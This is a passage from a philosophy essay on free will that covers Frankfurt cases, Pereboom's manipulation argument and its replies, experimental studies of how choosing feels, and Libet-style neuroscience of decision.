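A compatibilist who rejects step 2 still has to say what responsibility requires. Many philosophers thought it required at least leeway, the ability to do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects this requirement with everyday excuses such as "I had no choice." Harry Frankfurt attacked the requirement in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969).

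In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will manipulate Jones's brain so that he decides in favour of it. But Jones decides in favour for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have decided otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. This example goes further than Mara's locked bedroom door, which stops her from leaving but not from deciding to leave.

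One reply is that Jones could at least have produced the sign that triggers Black. The lecture notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* call this the "flicker of freedom". But a twitch seems too slight an alternative to explain why he is responsible. Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet raised a more serious difficulty. If the sign guarantees Jones's decision, the example assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist won't agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided otherwise.

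Caruso (2014), summarizing Derk Pereboom's book *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, describes a case Pereboom designed to avoid this dilemma. Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. He would refrain only for moral reasons, and only after paying them a certain amount of attention. He can pay them that much attention, and without interference he could then still decide either way. But a neuroscientist has secretly put a device in his brain that will make him cheat if his attention reaches that level. It never does, and he cheats on his own.

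Joe's inattention does not determine his decision, because at each moment he could still become more attentive a moment later. He could also have escaped blame by paying attention, because the device would then have taken over. But he didn't know this, so Pereboom thinks this way out can't be what makes him blameworthy. Someone who thinks blame requires leeway could answer that Joe is mainly to blame for not thinking harder about right and wrong, which he could have done. Still, it seems odd that a device that never switched on should remove his blame for the cheating itself.

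Frankfurt's case helps compatibilists less than it may appear to. Black closes Jones's alternatives but plays no part in producing his decision. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature close Mara's alternatives and also produce her decision. Frankfurt recognised this difference and proposed a new principle, that people are not responsible for an action if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. Mara also runs because she really wants to, so the principle does not excuse her. But earlier causes fixed what she really wants, so Schopenhauer's point still applies.

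### Wants about wants

In one sense, people can will what they will. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, observes that besides wanting to do things, people also want to have or lack certain desires. He calls a desire to act a first-order desire. Someone has a second-order volition if she wants a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves her. Mara has one if she wants her desire for fitness, and not her desire for warmth, to move her at 7:00.

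Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible:

- The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it. He has a desire to take the drug and a desire to refrain, and he wants the second to win. When he takes the drug, he does so against his will.
- The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires should move him. He may reason carefully about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be someone who takes it.
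- The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew it if it faded. He cannot have a different will, so his will is not free. But he takes the drug of his own free will, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

This explains why two people with the same craving can differ in how far their actions are their own. Compatibilists can also use it to say that Mara's run is her own, since she wants to run and wants that desire to move her to act.

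But second-order wants have causes too. Suppose a drug company secretly gave the willing addict both his craving and his delight in it. Frankfurt says that if one person deliberately turned another into a willing addict, both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compares them to two people who each flick a switch when either switch alone would have turned on the light. The comparison shows that one person's responsibility need not reduce the other's. It does not show that the addict is responsible at all, because neither person in the comparison was manipulated into flicking a switch.

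Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, raises a different problem. Second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so someone might not care which of them wins. Adding a third-order desire would only raise the question again. Frankfurt answered that the series stops when a person commits herself decisively to a desire. Watson finds this answer arbitrary. If a decisive commitment can stop the series, he argues, people could commit themselves directly to a course of action without first forming a higher-order desire. Frankfurt later developed his idea under the name "wholeheartedness", which Greenspan thinks works better as a requirement of free will than of responsibility.

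Watson distinguishes what people desire from what they value. A losing squash player may feel a strong desire to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, yet see nothing good about doing so. On this view, people act freely when their actions follow from what they judge worth doing. That seems closer to Mara's deliberation, which is about running and resting, and only occasionally about her own desires. Upbringing can also leave someone with an aversion to divorce that she no longer thinks justified, and Watson doesn't count it among her values. But upbringing may also have produced her present judgement that divorce is sometimes right, so values don't end the regress any more than second-order wants do.

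### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for a decision only if the process that produced it responds to reasons. A person using that process must recognise a sensible range of reasons for acting differently, and must act on such a reason in at least one possible situation. Mara's ordinary deliberation passes this test, since she would stay in bed if she had a fever. Black's plan doesn't affect the result, because the test applies only to the way Jones actually decided.

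The second half of the condition is easy to meet. Suppose Mara's phobia of dogs is so severe that only a fire in her flat would drive her into the street. Mara meets it because her decision-making responds to one very strong reason, but it would be harsh to blame her for staying in and missing a friend's birthday. Alfred Mele made this kind of objection. Fischer and Ravizza can require more responsiveness, but then they have to say how much, and there is probably no precise answer. This may not be a serious fault, since responsibility seems to come in degrees.

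They also require that, over the person's history, the process has become the person's own. This happens as children grow up and come to see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world and as fair targets for praise and blame. Without such a condition, a process that somebody installed overnight would count as long as it responded to reasons.

Mele's account focuses on how people acquired their wants and values. In his best-known example, Ann is an extremely productive philosopher who developed her devotion to work over many years. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests. The dean wants Beth to produce more, so he hires brainwashers who secretly erase her priorities and give her Ann's. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, entirely happy about it. She passes Frankfurt's test as well as Ann does, yet her new way of life doesn't seem to be her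 own.

Mele says the difference is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to examine and revise her values when they gave her new ones. Roughly, a person does not hold a value autonomously if others implanted it in this way, she can't practically get rid of it, and she didn't arrange the implanting herself. The last condition makes an exception for someone who pays a hypnotist to make her dislike cigarettes.

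This condition agrees with most people's reactions to sudden brainwashing, and determinism alone does not violate it. Mele stays neutral on whether compatibilism is true. But the condition is most convincing when there is an earlier self for the manipulators to bypass. Young children have hardly any ability to examine their values, and adults shape those values long before the children gain that ability.

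### Professor Plum

Pereboom tries to show that no condition of these kinds is enough. His argument, as Caruso sets it out, uses four stories in which Professor Plum decides to kill White for personal advantage. Cohen's story of Betty and the buttons follows the same pattern.

In every story, Plum satisfies the main compatibilist conditions. He is often selfish but sometimes acts morally, so the decision is in character. His desire to kill is not irresistible, and he wants it to be the desire that moves him. He would have refrained if he had expected sufficiently bad consequences for himself. The stories differ only in what determines his reasoning:

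1. Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to think about his situation. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and the decision to kill follows deterministically. He would not have killed White if they had left him alone.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life so that he would often reason egoistically, and they intended that he would end up making this decision in these circumstances.
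3. His community trained him to reason in this way before he was old enough to resist or change the training.
4. He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature determined how he would reason.

Pereboom expects people to agree that Plum does not deserve blame in the first story. Whether the interference happened a few seconds or forty years before the decision seems irrelevant, so Plum doesn't deserve blame in the second story either. Pereboom sees no difference between the second and third stories, or between the third and fourth, that could make Plum blameworthy. He thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision. If so, nobody in a deterministic world deserves blame, in the sense of deserving it simply for having knowingly done wrong, whatever good or harm would come of blaming them.

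One obvious difference is that other people shape Plum in the first three stories but not in the fourth. Dennett's account of control supports treating this difference as important, because neuroscientists have aims and the distant past doesn't. Pereboom answers by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance. This reply is fairly convincing for the first story. If a tumour suddenly made a generous man ruthless, people would want to excuse him even though nobody had planned it. The reply is less convincing for the second story, which without its designers is about a man born with a brain that inclined him to selfishness. Many people would blame him.

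### Drawing a line, or refusing to

Michael McKenna divided the replies into "soft-line" ones, on which Plum is responsible in some of the stories but not others, and "hard-line" ones, on which he may be responsible in all of them. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, notes that a soft-liner has to find a plausible compatibilist condition that Plum fails to meet in some of the stories.

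A relevant difference between Plum and ordinary determined people is easiest to find in the first story. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that direct interference stops Plum from acting intentionally at all. If that is right, his innocence in this story has no bearing on ordinary determined people, who do act intentionally. Demetriou also defends a soft-line answer in *The Soft-line Solution*, arguing that manipulation drastic enough to make Plum clearly innocent probably destroys his agency, and that if his agency is left intact, he is no longer clearly innocent. Pereboom revised the story to meet this challenge, so that the neuroscientists now press one button to make Plum more selfish and Plum does the reasoning himself. Pereboom points out that ordinary events, such as hearing that one's team has lost, can also make people more selfish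 for a while.

Mele's condition can also set the first story apart, since the button bypasses Plum's ability to decide how selfishly to think, but it does not separate the remaining stories. The programmers in the second story override no earlier values, and a normal childhood also leaves people with dispositions they had no chance to examine first. Fischer could appeal instead to the idea that Plum has made his way of deciding his own. Pereboom replies that Plum has as much of this ownership in the first story as in the second, or at least enough by Fischer's standards. A soft-line reply may therefore explain why brainwashing excuses people, but it has trouble showing that manipulation from birth differs from upbringing.

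McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, takes the hard line and starts the comparison with an ordinary determined person. He says it is not clear that this person isn't responsible. If there is no relevant difference between this person and one manipulated by neuroscientists, then it is not clear that the manipulated person isn't responsible either. McKenna accepts that this means resisting an attractive intuition.

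Pereboom thinks McKenna starts with the wrong kind of uncertainty. People ordinarily hold others responsible without considering any theory about the causes of all human behaviour. When they first consider determinism, the reasonable attitude is to keep an open mind and look for examples that might clarify the matter, and Plum's first story could be one. McKenna can stay just as uncertain when he considers that story only if he has already decided that no example could settle the question.

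This is a good reply, but both sides can use it. Someone with an open mind can also learn from the fourth story, in which an ordinary selfish man weighs his options and commits murder. Most people would need a strong argument to stop blaming him, and their reaction to remote-controlled brains is not obviously more trustworthy than their reaction to murder. Moore also considers McKenna and Sofia Jeppsson's further hard-line argument that we should look at the decision from the agent's own perspective, and concludes that the leading hard-line replies fail.

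A compatibilist can answer the stories differently. The soft line is plausible for the first one, where an outside event abruptly changes how Plum would have reasoned. The hard line seems better from the second story onwards, because Plum has lived his whole life with the same character and has had decades to reconsider it. But it implies that he deserves blame for a murder that other people planned when he was a baby. Frankfurt's switches make this slightly easier to accept, since we can blame Plum and still place plenty of blame on the neuroscientists. Anyone who still finds it unfair has a real reason to be an incompatibilist that does not depend on leeway.

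### Alarm clocks and habits

So far we have assumed that people's wants stay the same while they act on them. But wants change, partly because of people's own choices.

At 10:00 in the evening, Mara can influence what she will do at 7:00 the next morning. Suppose she knows that after a bad night her weight for comfort will rise from 3 to 6, enough to beat the 5 she gives fitness. She puts her alarm clock on the far side of the room, so that she has to get up to turn it off. By then the bed has cooled, and going back to it would give her only half the comfort. Going back to bed therefore scores 6 × 0.5 = 3, which is less than 5, so she runs. This is precommitment, which means restricting or changing one's later options to control one's later choices. By moving the clock, Mara leaves her weights at 7:00 unchanged but changes what she can get by acting on them.

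Practice changes the weights themselves, but more slowly. If Mara runs three times a week until spring, running may become easier and more enjoyable, and eventually she may not need the alarm. Nobody can choose to enjoy running at 7:00 on a particular morning, so Schopenhauer's saying is much more plausible about a single moment than about a year.

This gives people a limited kind of sourcehood. If Mara's wants in May include a love of running that she cultivated on purpose, they express her earlier choices as well as her genes and childhood. Plum, in the first story, lacks this sourcehood because he never had a chance to do anything about the wants the button gave him. Someone who knows that he loses his temper when he drinks, and keeps drinking, can't fully excuse himself by saying he was angry.

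Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, though he thinks North Americans tend to exaggerate how much and Europeans perhaps underestimate it. But Mara moved the alarm clock because she already cared about the race, knew her own weakness and was organised enough to plan ahead. If she acquired those traits through earlier efforts, even earlier traits explain why she made those efforts and how well they went. Eventually we reach her first attempt to shape herself, perhaps as a small child, which came entirely from heredity, experience or chance. Someone with less patience or worse parents might have tried just as sincerely and failed.

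Dennett argued in *Elbow Room* that differences in people's early advantages matter less as time passes. A head start would make a sprint unfair, he said, but a small one hardly matters in a marathon, because so much other good and bad luck follows. The philosopher Bruce Waller objected that early advantages tend to grow. A child who finds reading easy reads more, gets better at it and receives more encouragement, while a child who struggles may soon give up. Lemos (2017), in *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will*, thinks Waller's criticisms still cause trouble for Dennett's compatibilism. Waller seems right on this point, and his objection applies whether or not determinism is true. It gives us reason to adjust blame to people's opportunities, but it doesn't follow that everyone has had equally little influence on their own character.

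### The demand for an ultimate origin

Strawson's regress also requires that a responsible person be responsible for *every* earlier state that explains her choice. Dennett uses a puzzle from David Sanford to illustrate what may be wrong with this. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, and there have been only finitely many mammals. It seems to follow that there have never been any, because the first would have had no mammal for a mother. In fact mammals evolved gradually from ancestors that were not mammals, with no sharp boundary at any generation. Dennett thinks that responsible people likewise develop gradually from infants who are responsible for nothing. Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, holds that free will of this ordinary kind is enough to justify praise and blame.

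The analogy shows that a regress argument can contain a mistake even when each step looks harmless. But Strawson can reply that being a mammal does not depend on having earned mammalian features, whereas deserving punishment may depend on having earned one's character. Dennett has to deny that it does and treat responsibility as a set of abilities that people can acquire through causes they did not control. That is plausible for many abilities, since a pianist can play a sonata even though she did not choose whether her parents bought a piano.

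Yudkowsky's *The Ultimate Source* returns to the rescue from the burning orphanage and supposes that the rescuer would not have gone in if their parents hadn't taught them to help others. Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't mean the parents made the decision. Events have many causes, and each cause can have causes of its own, so "my upbringing caused it" and "my decision caused it" can both be true. The parents also affected the rescue only by affecting the rescuer, so if a different upbringing had produced exactly the same brain in front of the same fire, the same rescue would have followed.

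He then asks what being an *ultimate* source would involve. Controlling one's own personality and entire past, as a novelist controls a character's, would not be enough, because the novelist chooses according to tastes that something else produced. An ultimate source would have to determine her own life without that life having first influenced her. Yudkowsky imagines Jane, who travels back in time, builds herself out of atoms and directs her own childhood. Even Jane would fail the test, because that childhood would already have shaped her by the time she directed it.

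Strawson agrees that nobody could meet the demand, but he concludes that ordinary ideas of responsibility are false because they contain it. Yudkowsky sees no reason to interpret freedom as something that not even a time machine could provide. An impossible demand does seem a poor guide to what people lose if determinism is true, because they would lack ultimate origination in any world. But Yudkowsky's point about parents applies equally to the neuroscientists who programmed Plum. They too affected the murder only by affecting the murderer, and the same brain would have made the same decision whatever its history. Rejecting the demand for ultimate origins therefore does not defeat Pereboom's argument, which concerns only whether a person can deserve blame for a decision fixed by outside causes.

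The LessWrong essay *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* (2026) defends a similar view. It answers the neuroscientist Sam Harris, who argues that people do not author their choices because they did not create the brains that make them. The essay's author accepts that nobody chose what they started with, but holds that people can reflect on their values, reshape them over time and act for reasons they endorse. The author suggests judging whether someone had free will in a situation by whether they deliberated. By this standard, a person with a gun to their head has a little free will because they can still consider fighting back, but usually too little to make them responsible.

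The test distinguishes choosing a drink from having a muscle spasm, and being persuaded from being pushed, but it doesn't distinguish Plum's four stories from one another, since he deliberates in all of them. The essay's remarks about reshaping one's values could help with the first story, but not with one in which Plum is programmed from birth and can still reshape his values. One reader commented that the author and Harris agree about how brains work and differ only over the words "choice" and "free will". That may be true of much of their disagreement, but whether Plum deserves to suffer for killing White is harder to treat as a question about words, because two people could agree on every definition and still disagree about what it would be fair to do to him.

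## Whether the feeling of choice is mistaken if determinism is true

At 7:00, Mara feels that she can either run or stay in bed. Whether determinism would make this feeling mistaken depends on the conditions under which the feeling would be accurate, and philosophers who have examined their own experience disagree about those conditions.

### What it feels like to choose

The American philosopher John Searle described a sense that we could be doing something else right now, "all other conditions remaining the same". C. A. Campbell, a Scottish libertarian, could not help believing that it was "quite absolutely" up to him which of two open possibilities he adopted. If they describe the feeling correctly, Mara feels that she could run given exactly the past, wants and thoughts she has. Determinism allows only one outcome from those conditions, so her feeling would be mistaken if determinism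 is true.

John Stuart Mill described the feeling differently. Taking the example of a murder he had decided against, he said he was conscious that he could have committed it only if his desire to do so had been stronger than his horror of it. He thought that when we imagine having acted differently, we always imagine having known or wanted something different. Adolf Grünbaum gave much the same description in 1952. On this account, which resembles Moore's conditional reading of "could", Mara's feeling may be accurate even if determinism is true.

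Each side expected everyone else to agree. Keith Lehrer, who sided with Campbell, could not believe that other people found anything different in their own experience. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, suspect that philosophers interpret their own experience in light of their theories. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because David Hume, a compatibilist, still thought that people have an experience of undetermined liberty, which he called false.

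Descriptions of sourcehood differ just as much. When Timothy O'Connor decides to go for a walk, it seems to him that he produces the decision in view of his reasons, and that the reasons don't cause it. Dennett reports that we have to wait and see how we are going to decide, and that the decision then "bubbles up to consciousness from we know not where". Pereboom (2015), in *The phenomenology of agency and deterministic agent causation*, takes a middle position. He thinks that experience, together with other considerations, supports the idea that people themselves, and not merely states inside them, cause their actions. But he denies that experience strongly supports libertarianism, since a person could be a cause in this sense and still be determined.

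### Asking people who are not philosophers

To get past this disagreement, Nahmias and colleagues surveyed 96 undergraduates who had not yet studied free will. The students imagined having made a tough decision and thinking "I could have chosen otherwise", then picked the statement that best described what they meant. Sixty-two percent chose Mill's reading, that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different. Thirty-five percent chose Searle's, that they could have done so even if everything had been exactly the same. The other 3% chose neither.

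A smaller survey asked 33 people what they would mean by "I could have made that putt" after missing an easy shot at golf. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin had insisted that he would mean he could have made it under precisely the same conditions. Only 24% agreed with him, while 43% said that something would have had to be different.

Both surveys concern judgements about the past, which may differ from what people feel while they are choosing. Nahmias and colleagues therefore asked twelve people to think aloud as they chose between three apartments. The participants said things like "Five miles from campus – that's too far", and nobody mentioned a self that settled an otherwise undetermined choice. But people comparing apartments would be unlikely to mention one even if they felt it.

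In 1927 the psychologist Honoria Wells had tried a more intensive method. Six trained observers, including Wells, learned the tastes of eight liquids with nonsense names and then chose between two at a time, over hundreds of trials. One reported that the liquid called Ziv "seemed to draw me". The observers began to describe an active self only after they had noticed something missing from their reports and received instructions to look for it. They may have learned to notice an experience they had been having all along, or the instructions may have created it.

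Wells's observers also felt less in control when two liquids appealed to them almost equally. In a later survey by Malcolm Westcott, respondents rated seven situations for how free they felt, and gave the lowest rating to choosing between two important and apparently equal options. This is awkward for libertarians such as van Inwagen and Kane, who think that free choices occur mainly in close decisions. They can reply that people may be freest when they don't feel free, but then they can't also rely on the feeling as evidence.

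### Sleds, trees and buttons

Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, found the opposite. They objected that the 2004 survey told people to think "I could have chosen otherwise" without checking whether they had felt this. It also asked about tough decisions, in which "I could not have done otherwise" may only express commitment. Martin Luther supposedly said "I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his writings, but he may still have felt that the choice was up to him.

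Their own studies used simple choices. In the first, people recruited online imagined riding a sled toward a fork and rated on a seven-point scale whether it felt as if they could go either left or right. Others imagined that the ride had happened many years ago and rated whether they could have gone the other way. Only people who answered 5 or more continued.

The researchers then taught these participants about determinism, which they called "causal completeness" to avoid unwanted associations. They explained that if someone replayed the entire past up to the eruption of Mount St Helens in 1980, the volcano would erupt again. Likewise, if someone replayed everything that led Barack Obama to pick Joe Biden as his running mate, including Obama's thoughts, he would pick Biden again. The researchers used true-or-false questions to check whether participants confused this with fatalism, by thinking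 that the volcano would have erupted even without the earthquake that caused it, and whether they understood that, under causal completeness, earlier events make a decision inevitable. Anyone who answered wrongly got an explanation and one more try.

Finally, those who passed rated whether, if causal completeness is true, something was mistaken about how the decision had felt or about what they had said. The second study used 50-cent donations, some imagined and some real, and asked instead whether participants couldn't really have chosen differently. In the third, participants chose between two buttons, one of which paid a five-cent bonus. Half answered questions about being able to press either button, and the other half about not knowing which one paid.

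| Study and choice | Completed | Reached the last question | Mean answer (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Sled ride, imagined as happening now | 33 | 27 | 4.93 |
| 1: Sled ride, imagined as long ago | 49 | 45 | 5.24 |
| 2: Two tree charities, imagined donation | 42 | 35 | 5.60 |
| 2: Two tree charities, real donation | 42 | 37 | 5.78 |
| 2: Trees or children with cancer, real donation | 50 | 40 | 5.85 |
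| 3: Being able to press either button | 47 | 41 | 5.34 |
| 3: Not knowing which button pays | 44 | 38 | 2.66 |

A mean above 4 indicates that participants tended to find their experience, or their judgement about the past, inconsistent with determinism. All six means for ability are above 4, and none is likely to be due to chance. The results did not clearly differ between real and imagined choices, or between choices with and without moral weight. Participants did not think determinism conflicted with ignorance, so they were not simply agreeing with whatever they read.

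### What the answers measure

The last question in the second study was not directly about experience. Participants had just learned that, under causal completeness, Obama "had to" pick Biden, so they could agree that they couldn't have chosen differently by applying this lesson, whatever their own choice had felt like. The third study has the same weakness. The first avoids it by asking whether the feeling itself was mistaken, and its mean was the lowest of the six, at 4.93. That is still above the midpoint, but it comes from only 27 people.

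*Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (2026), a survey of this research, raises two further doubts. Participants had to recall their experience after a lesson on determinism, which may have affected what they recalled. The button study also asked about ignorance of which option pays, whereas philosophers who explain the sense of alternatives by epistemic openness mean ignorance of which option one will choose.

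Passing a simple true-or-false test on determinism may not show much understanding of it. In 2023 Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues questioned people who had passed such a test. In one group, about 95% agreed with at least one statement that confused determinism with fatalism. In another, about 95% agreed with at least one statement implying that beliefs and desires have no effects in a deterministic world. In a third, about two-thirds made assumptions that contradict determinism.

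Misunderstanding may have affected the results of Deery and colleagues, but some of their data suggest that it did not cause them. In the imagined donation, the twelve people who needed correcting saw less conflict between determinism and their experience than those who understood at once (mean answers of 4.82 and 5.96). If confusion had made people see a conflict, we would expect the confused to see more of it. The groups were small, though, and most of the other conditions showed no such difference.

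The 2026 survey also describes four problems that affect any study of this kind:

- **Heterogeneity.** People may differ in how choosing feels to them, and the same person may feel differently on different occasions. There would then be no single experience for a theory of free will to fit.
- **Cognitive penetration.** Beliefs may shape experience. If a libertarian's choices feel undetermined because she believes that they are, she can't use the feeling to support the belief.
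- **Reliability.** Most people can tell coffee from apple juice but can't describe the details of its flavour. They may likewise know that they are deliberating without being able to report whether their options feel open given exactly the same past.
- **Relevance.** People may act freely without deliberating, so studies of deliberation may leave out much of what free will involves.

The most serious problem for the dispute between Searle and Mill seems to be whether people can reliably report how choosing feels. While Mara thinks about puddles and the race in May, she doesn't need to consider what she is holding fixed when she thinks "I could run". If a researcher asks her later, she may have to work out an answer, which would be a new judgement rather than a report of how the choice felt. The experiments also tested only leeway, so they don't show whether people feel that they are the ultimate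 source of their choices.

### Whether people misread the experience

Terry Horgan thinks that many people, including himself at times, misread their experience when they are inclined to judge that it conflicts with determinism. In *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?*, Horgan and Timmons (2022) distinguish between an experience that doesn't present a choice as determined and one that presents the choice as *not* determined. Someone looking at the front of a house doesn't see a back garden, but they don't see that there is no garden either. Similarly, Mara isn't aware of earlier states determining her decision, and she may mistake this for an awareness that they don't determine it.

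Horgan and Timmons identify a second source of confusion: the causation people see is typically something like one billiard ball hitting another, and choosing feels nothing like that. But nobody experiences digestion or the firing of nerves in this way either, and these are also causal processes, so a choice can feel unlike a collision without feeling uncaused. They add that an experience of *undetermined* choice would have no obvious use. A hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards her needs to distinguish what she can control, her own position, from what she can't, the boulder's path. She can do this without any impression of whether her decision to jump is determined.

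Deery (2014), in *Is agentive experience compatible with determinism?*, repeats an objection by Shaun Nichols. People don't notice the causes of their headaches or their choices, yet they don't conclude that headaches are undetermined. Horgan therefore has to explain why they mistakenly draw that conclusion about choices.

Deery later proposed his own explanation, which *The Experience of Free Agency* (Deery and Nahmias, 2023) sets out. While Mara compares her options, she treats her choice as something that can take either value and ignores whatever causes it. If someone then asks her to think of it as part of a deterministic world, she has to treat it as having only one possible value. The two ways of thinking seem to conflict, and she may conclude that her experience rules out determinism. But the first way leaves out the causes without denying that there are any. Ismael compares the two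 to views of a building from close up and from far away.

This explanation fits the experiments well, because participants had to think about a single choice in both ways. It also answers the objection about headaches, since people don't choose among possible headaches when they plan. It is probably the best available explanation of why people who feel nothing about determinism would still report a conflict with it.

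However, an experience that isn't about determinism could still be mistaken if determinism is true. If someone has locked Mara's bedroom door, her feeling that she can go out is mistaken, even though the feeling isn't about locks. Similarly, if determinism is true and the consequence argument is sound, she can't do one of the two things she feels able to do, so her feeling is mistaken if it includes a sense of real leeway.

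So Horgan also needs a compatibilist account of "can". On his account, people ordinarily call a choice free when nothing like a threat or an irresistible addiction interferes, but merely raising the question of determinism makes them apply a much stricter standard. Deery doubts this, because similar worries can arise without any mention of determinism. In Frankfurt's story, for example, people may wonder whether Jones acted freely once they learn that Black would have stopped him from deciding otherwise. Horgan and Timmons grant that incompatibilists could still use the consequence argument even if the experience of choosing includes nothing about determinism. But libertarians would lose a piece of evidence, because they could no longer claim that people directly experience their choices as undetermined.

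### An accurate illusion

In his 2014 paper, Deery uses David Chalmers's account of colour to offer compatibilists a way to accept Searle's description. A red apple looks as if a simple quality, redness, covers its surface. Physicists find no such quality there, so in one sense everyone who sees colours is under an illusion. But people still need to distinguish between seeing a red apple and hallucinating one. Chalmers therefore argues that the experience has two kinds of content. The first is accurate only if the apple has the simple quality, and the second is accurate if it has whatever property normally causes experiences of red.

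Deery suggests that the experience of choice also has two kinds of content. One is accurate only if libertarianism is true. The other is accurate if the person has whatever properties people normally have when they feel free to choose. Suppose you wake in the night and feel that you can either switch on the light or leave it off. On an ordinary night, the second kind is accurate even if determinism is true. If a drug has secretly paralysed you, neither kind of content is accurate.

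Any compatibilist theory should respect the distinction between the two nights, but the method makes it rather easy for an experience to count as accurate. At dawn the sun seems to climb while the ground stays still. The Earth's rotation normally causes this experience, so by the same method the experience would have an accurate content. That gives us a way to distinguish a real sunrise from a film of one, but it does not show that the sun climbs. Libertarians can likewise accept Deery's second content and deny that it is the freedom people seemed to have. Deery admits that he has more to explain about how the properties present in a deterministic world could play the role of libertarian freedom.

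Illusionists accept Searle's description and hold that the experience is false. Deery and Nahmias point out that even someone with no interest in blame or punishment would then be under an illusion at almost every moment of her waking life. Choices might still feel undetermined after people learn about determinism, just as the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after people measure them.

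An illusionist can still be a compatibilist. On a view that Horgan and Timmons examine and reject, Mara's experience of choice is always false but the statement "Mara ran freely" can be true, just as "the apple is red" can be true even though nothing has the simple quality that the apple seems to have. They object that the cases differ, because anyone who looks at an apple can tell that redness seems to be a quality of its surface, but nobody can tell by introspection alone whether a choice feels undetermined or merely doesn't feel determined. This seems right, and it makes illusionism less secure than the survey results may suggest. Many respondents *judge* that their experience conflicts with determinism, but we would expect this whether they are describing the experience correctly or misreading it.

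O'Connor draws the opposite conclusion from Searle's description. He argues that we should assume things are roughly as they appear unless we have strong reasons to think otherwise, and choices appear to be undetermined. Deery and colleagues think their experiments support his account of how choices appear, but they don't accept his conclusion. The principle is reasonable for tables and chairs, but it helps much less here if, as sceptics say, a deterministic brain could produce the same feeling.

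### Brain activity before awareness

Neuroscientists have raised a separate doubt about whether conscious decisions cause actions. It seems to Mara that she gets up because she decided to. If her brain had settled whether she would get up before she became aware of deciding, her conscious decision might have come too late to affect what she did. Determinism does not imply that this happens, and it could also happen in an indeterministic brain.

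The doubt comes from experiments that the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published in the early 1980s. As *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* describes, six participants flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they wanted to, while watching a spot of light that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes recorded their brain activity over forty trials, and the average showed a slow build-up, called the readiness potential, that began 500 to 550 milliseconds before the movement. The reported awareness came 350 to 400 milliseconds after the build-up began, only about 150 milliseconds before the movement.

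The participants had consciously agreed to move before the build-up began, as *The performance of mind* points out, and only their awareness of exactly when they would move came later. This counts against the conclusion, drawn by many commentators, that the brain settles a decision before the person is aware of it. Libet himself did not reject free will, and thought that people could consciously veto a movement that their brains had begun to prepare.

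Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, looked for brain activity that preceded such vetoes. Their participants freely chose whether to press a key quickly or hold back briefly, and brain activity before the choice predicted decisions to hold back. This is a problem for anyone who hoped that a veto would come from outside the chain of causes, but compatibilists expect a decision to hold back to have causes in the brain too.

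In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene questioned whether the readiness potential reflects a decision. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down. They proposed that when people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, they move when this drift, added to a weak general urge, happens to cross a threshold. Researchers who line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average them will see a gradual rise, because they have selected stretches of activity that end at the threshold.

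A river that rises and falls at random would produce the same pattern. If we looked only at the hours before each flood, the average level would climb steadily towards the top of the bank. The start of that climb wouldn't show that a flood was already under way, because many similar rises would have subsided. On Schurger's model, the brain commits to moving when the activity crosses the threshold, which is much closer to the time that people report.

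In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues found earlier signs of a choice. Participants in a brain scanner pressed a left or right button whenever they liked, and a computer program used patterns of brain activity to predict which one. The predictions were right only about 60% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* therefore overstates the result when it says that brain activity encodes the outcome at least 7 to 10 seconds before people are aware of it. The friend who predicts Mara's runs is right nine times in ten without a scanner. The early activity may be only a slight leaning towards one button, which people might follow because they have no reason to prefer the other.

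The psychologist Daniel Wegner went further than Libet and called conscious will an illusion. Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, interprets Wegner as suggesting that one system in the brain produces our actions while another produces the feeling of having willed them. Nahmias finds the evidence fascinating but inconclusive.

### Decisions with something at stake

Flexing a finger at an arbitrary moment is very different from deliberating. Libet distinguished "acting now" from deliberating about whether to act, and his participants had nothing to deliberate about. Soon's participants had two options but no reasons to weigh.

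In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues compared arbitrary decisions with ones that had consequences. Participants pressed a button to choose between two charities. In some trials their choice could send $1,000 to the charity they preferred, while in others both charities would receive the same amount either way. The researchers found the usual readiness potential before the arbitrary choices, but not before the ones that mattered. This fits Schurger's model, because people with a reason to choose one option don't need random drift to decide.

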